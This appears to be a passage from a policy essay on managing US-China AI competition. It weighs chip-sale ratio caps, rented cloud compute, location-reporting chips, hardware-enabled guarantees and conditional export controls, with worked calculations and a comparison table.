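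This history shows that trade controls and arms control can coexist, but not that the trade controls helped. The comparison with AI also fails in important ways, because CoCom restricted the tools for making weapons, while the treaties limited missiles and launchers, most of which each country could count by satellite. With AI, the US refuses to sell China the same advanced chips that inspectors would need to count, so negotiators would find it much harder to keep trade out of a deal on AI training.

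The balance of power was also different, because by 1972 the Soviet Union had a nuclear force roughly equal to the American one and could expand it without American parts. China is behind in AI, and many of its laboratories still train on American chips. McGuire adds that Soviet and American leaders reached their first agreements, on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them both. Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience.

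### Capping sales by ratio

A cap on chip sales to China would let American companies sell there while preserving most of the American advantage in computing power. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), an article in AI Frontiers, proposes limits on both quality and quantity. The US would sell only chips about as good as the best ones China can make in commercial quantities. It would also keep its total computing power at about eight or nine times China's.

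The January 2026 rule for the H200 sets a ratio of 2 to 1. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, this ratio compares the processing power of new shipments to American and Chinese customers. Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead compare the two countries' total computing power, a ratio they estimate is currently between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

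If the US has a stock of computing power *S*, China has *C*, and the US wants to keep a ratio of *R* to 1, the room for sales is

*S* / *R* − *C*

Suppose the US has the equivalent of 40 million H100 chips and China has 4 million. The Chinese figure is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026.

| Ratio the US wants to keep | China's permitted total (H100-equivalents) | Room for sales (H100-equivalents) |
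|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 4 million | None |
| 9 to 1 | 4.4 million | 440,000 |
| 8 to 1 | 5 million | 1 million |
| 2 to 1 | 20 million | 16 million |

The last row shows what could happen if the US applied a 2 to 1 limit to every new generation of chips for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the January rule could allow sales of two million H200s in the short run. In this example, those chips would reduce the ratio from 10 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1 and shorten the American lead by nearly two months. Sales up to the 8 to 1 limit would shorten it by about one month.

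Some members of Congress want a stricter cap. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), its chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's. He would let the US sell chips slightly better than China's best, to keep Chinese buyers interested, and would have the intelligence agencies estimate China's total computing power every year.

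The estimate of China's stock is the weak point of any such cap. If the United States has 40 million H100-equivalents, and that is between 9 and 12 times China's stock, then China has between 3.3 and 4.4 million. An 8 to 1 limit would then leave room for sales of between 560,000 and 1.7 million. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed even more, with the US government counting 200,000 chips and SemiAnalysis about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that a yearly estimate could lead officials to approve or block a whole year of orders by mistake, and that the chips would stay in use long after anyone corrected the figure.

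A cap also gives China a reason to hide chips it has, because every chip it reveals reduces the number it can buy. The US government could stop selling if China's total rose above the limit, but it couldn't make China build less. The limit also rises with the American stock, so the rule wouldn't slow the growth in compute that shortens the response window during a pause. If the American stock doubled, the 8 to 1 cap would let China have 10 million H100-equivalents.

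The Chinese government would not have to sign anything, but it would have to let the chips in, which it has mostly refused to do with the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that the US also has trouble enforcing the H200's license conditions once the chips are in China. A buyer could pass the chips to the Chinese military without changing the ratio.

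### Renting computing power instead of selling chips

Unlike a sale, renting lets a provider check its customers and cut them off. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) adds that each rental renewal gives the US another chance to negotiate, while sales offer one only when buyers replace their chips, every three or four years. Moolenaar suggested in his letter that cloud providers log each computing job, refuse military customers and stop any Chinese customer that tried to train a frontier model.

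Renting American computing power to Chinese companies, within limits, could preserve some trade and let the US government see how they use it. Customers could try to avoid the limits by using front companies or dividing a job among providers. Ending a contract would prevent further training on the rented computers, but a laboratory could keep any model it had already downloaded.

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* favours banning chip sales while giving Chinese companies broad cloud access, but accepts that they and their government would probably find the offer condescending. Chinese laboratories would have to do some of their most valuable work on machines that American companies own, monitor and can switch off. The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 would also give them good reason to doubt that access would last. Renting would be less one-sided if American companies relied on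 Chinese data centres in the same way, but they don't.

The November 2026 rule moves away from this approach. According to the National Law Review, chip suppliers must now obtain and keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own those customers. The rule therefore requires some of the transparency that renting would need, but leaves fewer customers to observe.

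The rule covers chip exports and transfers, so it seems to leave data centres inside the US mostly unaffected. Congress may change that with the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring some foreign use of computers in the US under export controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The House has passed the bill, but the Carnegie Endowment reported that it is opposed by industry groups and by foreign governments worried about such broad American power over an international service.

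### Chips that report their location

Chips that report their location would make smuggling easier to detect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would originally have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require this feature on advanced chips for export. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

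It is now close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but has not yet passed this one. The current version would require the Commerce Department to make sellers track the location of chips sent abroad or keep a monitored inventory.

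Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists the ways to comply as site inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Signals are the hardest to evade. One method is to send a chip a message from a server and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Malaysia could answer a server in Singapore that quickly, but not if it were moved to Beijing.

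In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. On November 30, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the US would have to use its tracking software.

Location checks can begin without any agreement with China, because they mainly catch chips that smugglers divert from other countries. They would also help an inspector count American chips. But a smuggler can disconnect a chip, and the missing signal would show only that something may be wrong. The act also does not authorize anyone to switch off a stolen chip. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require each advanced chip to confirm that it has a valid operating license before it can go online.

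Chinese officials drew "red lines" on chip tracking in a meeting with Nvidia, according to an August 2025 Bloomberg report cited in Moolenaar's letter. Tracking requirements could give the officials another reason to tell companies to buy Huawei chips, which would carry no American tracking system.

### Chips that enforce an agreement

A more ambitious design would have chips from both countries prove that their owners were following agreed rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a separate security processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. Depending on the agreement, the processor could report what the chip had done or prevent it from breaking the rules.

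Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show when two countries would keep such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each country. Winning an AI race is worth *V*, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. If one country cheats, the other finds out and both race. Let *d* be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and *f* the probability that the country that cheated first wins if it doesn't. Neither country gains by cheating when

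*V* × (1 − *d*) × *f* < 1

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. A country would then cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 percent. Other values change the result a good deal:

| Value of winning (*V*) | Cheating pays above this chance of winning, if *d* is 10% | The same, if *d* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93% | Never pays |
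| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |

Fast detection keeps *f* near 50 percent, because the other country can respond before the cheater has gained much. This is enough for a stable agreement in most of the table, but not if winning is worth 3. If the danger is great enough, cheating is never worthwhile, even for a country certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give that threshold as *d* > 1 / *V*, but their own inequality gives *d* > 1 − 1 / *V*. At a value of 1.5, the threshold is therefore 33 percent instead of 67, so agreements are stable at lower levels of danger than they state.

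The same calculation shows why the leading country might not join an agreement in the first place. With *V* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning values the race at 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. It would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 percent, or if the follower offered concessions that raised the agreement's value above 1.08. The follower, with a 20 percent chance of winning, values the race at only 0.27 and would sign. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes agreements look more stable than they might be.

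Chips that only report violations leave both countries able to start racing immediately if the agreement fails. Chips that block violations avoid this problem, but a country that secretly bypassed the block could advance while its rival's chips remained blocked. That would raise *f* and make the agreement less stable.

Neither government would trust a security processor that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest a joint design, or two processors on each chip, one from each bloc, that would shut the chip down if their results disagreed. They expect the cost of security to be tolerable even if the second processor doubled it, for example from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. International staff would watch the factories and take some finished chips apart. If someone sabotaged 1,000 chips and the staff tested one chip in every thousand produced, they would have a 63 percent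 chance of finding at least one of the sabotaged chips.

Hardware guarantees could do more than the other arrangements to enforce limits on training, but they also require the most from both countries. Each would have to open its chip factories, register its data centres and deal with the many existing chips that lack a security processor. Even then, a thief might need to break into only one protected chip to steal a powerful model.

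### Controls with published terms for lifting them

The US government could announce exactly what China would have to do to get relief from particular controls. If it kept to those terms, Chinese leaders would have more reason to expect relief from signing an AI agreement and less reason to expect it from waiting.

CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains why export controls make poor bargaining tools. Governments once changed them when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, not to gain an advantage in negotiations. But in June 2025, the US lifted new controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in return for Chinese rare earths. CSIS argues that such trades make allies doubt that the controls were ever about security, and worry that the US will change its policy after they have adopted controls too.

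Easing the controls in return for verified limits on China's AI would be closer to the older practice, because China would be reducing the danger that justified the controls. Many experts would still oppose it. MacCarthy and Schonander, for example, reject giving China more powerful chips in exchange for restrictions on open-weight models.

The US would reduce the risk by taking small, reversible steps. For instance, if inspectors confirmed China's chip production, the US might relax a sales cap from 9:1 to 8:1, which would amount to about 560,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example. It could provide the first part of that computing power through the cloud and withdraw access if China broke the terms.

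China would also need protection against American cheating. The US could lift one control and replace it with another, and it has many to choose from. CSIS counts an average of 10 Chinese companies added to the Entity List each year between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024. CSIS recommends talks on how each country adds companies to such lists, removes them and checks the final users of exported goods. These talks would not cover limits on AI, but they could establish rules that made a later promise to lift controls more believable.

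Congress could make such a promise harder to give. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress more say over changes to export rules. That could make it harder for later administrations to loosen them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But if Congress wrote the terms for relief into law, China would have more reason to believe them.

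Public terms can also make a deal harder for the other government to accept. A US law passed at the end of 1974 denied normal trade terms to Communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government saw the law as interference in its domestic affairs and rejected a trade agreement with the US in January 1975. Chinese leaders might react similarly to a list of demands from Washington, so the two governments would probably have to negotiate the terms privately before publishing them.

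### What each could do, and which could start now

The arrangements help with different parts of international governance:

| Arrangement | Warning of incidents | Sharing tests and safety methods | Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | Mutual limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety talks | Strong help | Strong help | Some help, through shared warnings | Little help |
| Ratio cap | None | None | Little help | Preserves a lead but limits only one country |
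| Rented computing | Little help | Little help | Providers can refuse dangerous customers | Reveals training on rented chips only |
| Location-reporting chips | None | None | Exposes some smuggling | Helps count American chips |
| Hardware guarantees | Little help | Can show that a developer followed safety rules | Strong help if nearly all advanced chips have them | Strongest help |
| Conditional controls | Little help | Risks half-hearted work | Could reward export limits | Gives China a reason to accept limits |

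Separate talks can start with almost no trust, and the US and China have already begun limited ones. The US could also adopt a ratio cap, offer rented computing or require location reports without an agreement. China could still refuse to buy or rent, so acting alone guarantees the US the restrictions but not China's cooperation.

Conditional controls need an agreement on what counts as compliance and who checks it. Hardware guarantees also need an agreement before either country installs them widely, but engineers could design and test them much earlier. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could expand fairly quickly, while one secure enough for rivals to rely on would take longer. Starting the design work now wouldn't commit either government to a limit, and would shorten the wait if they later agreed on one.
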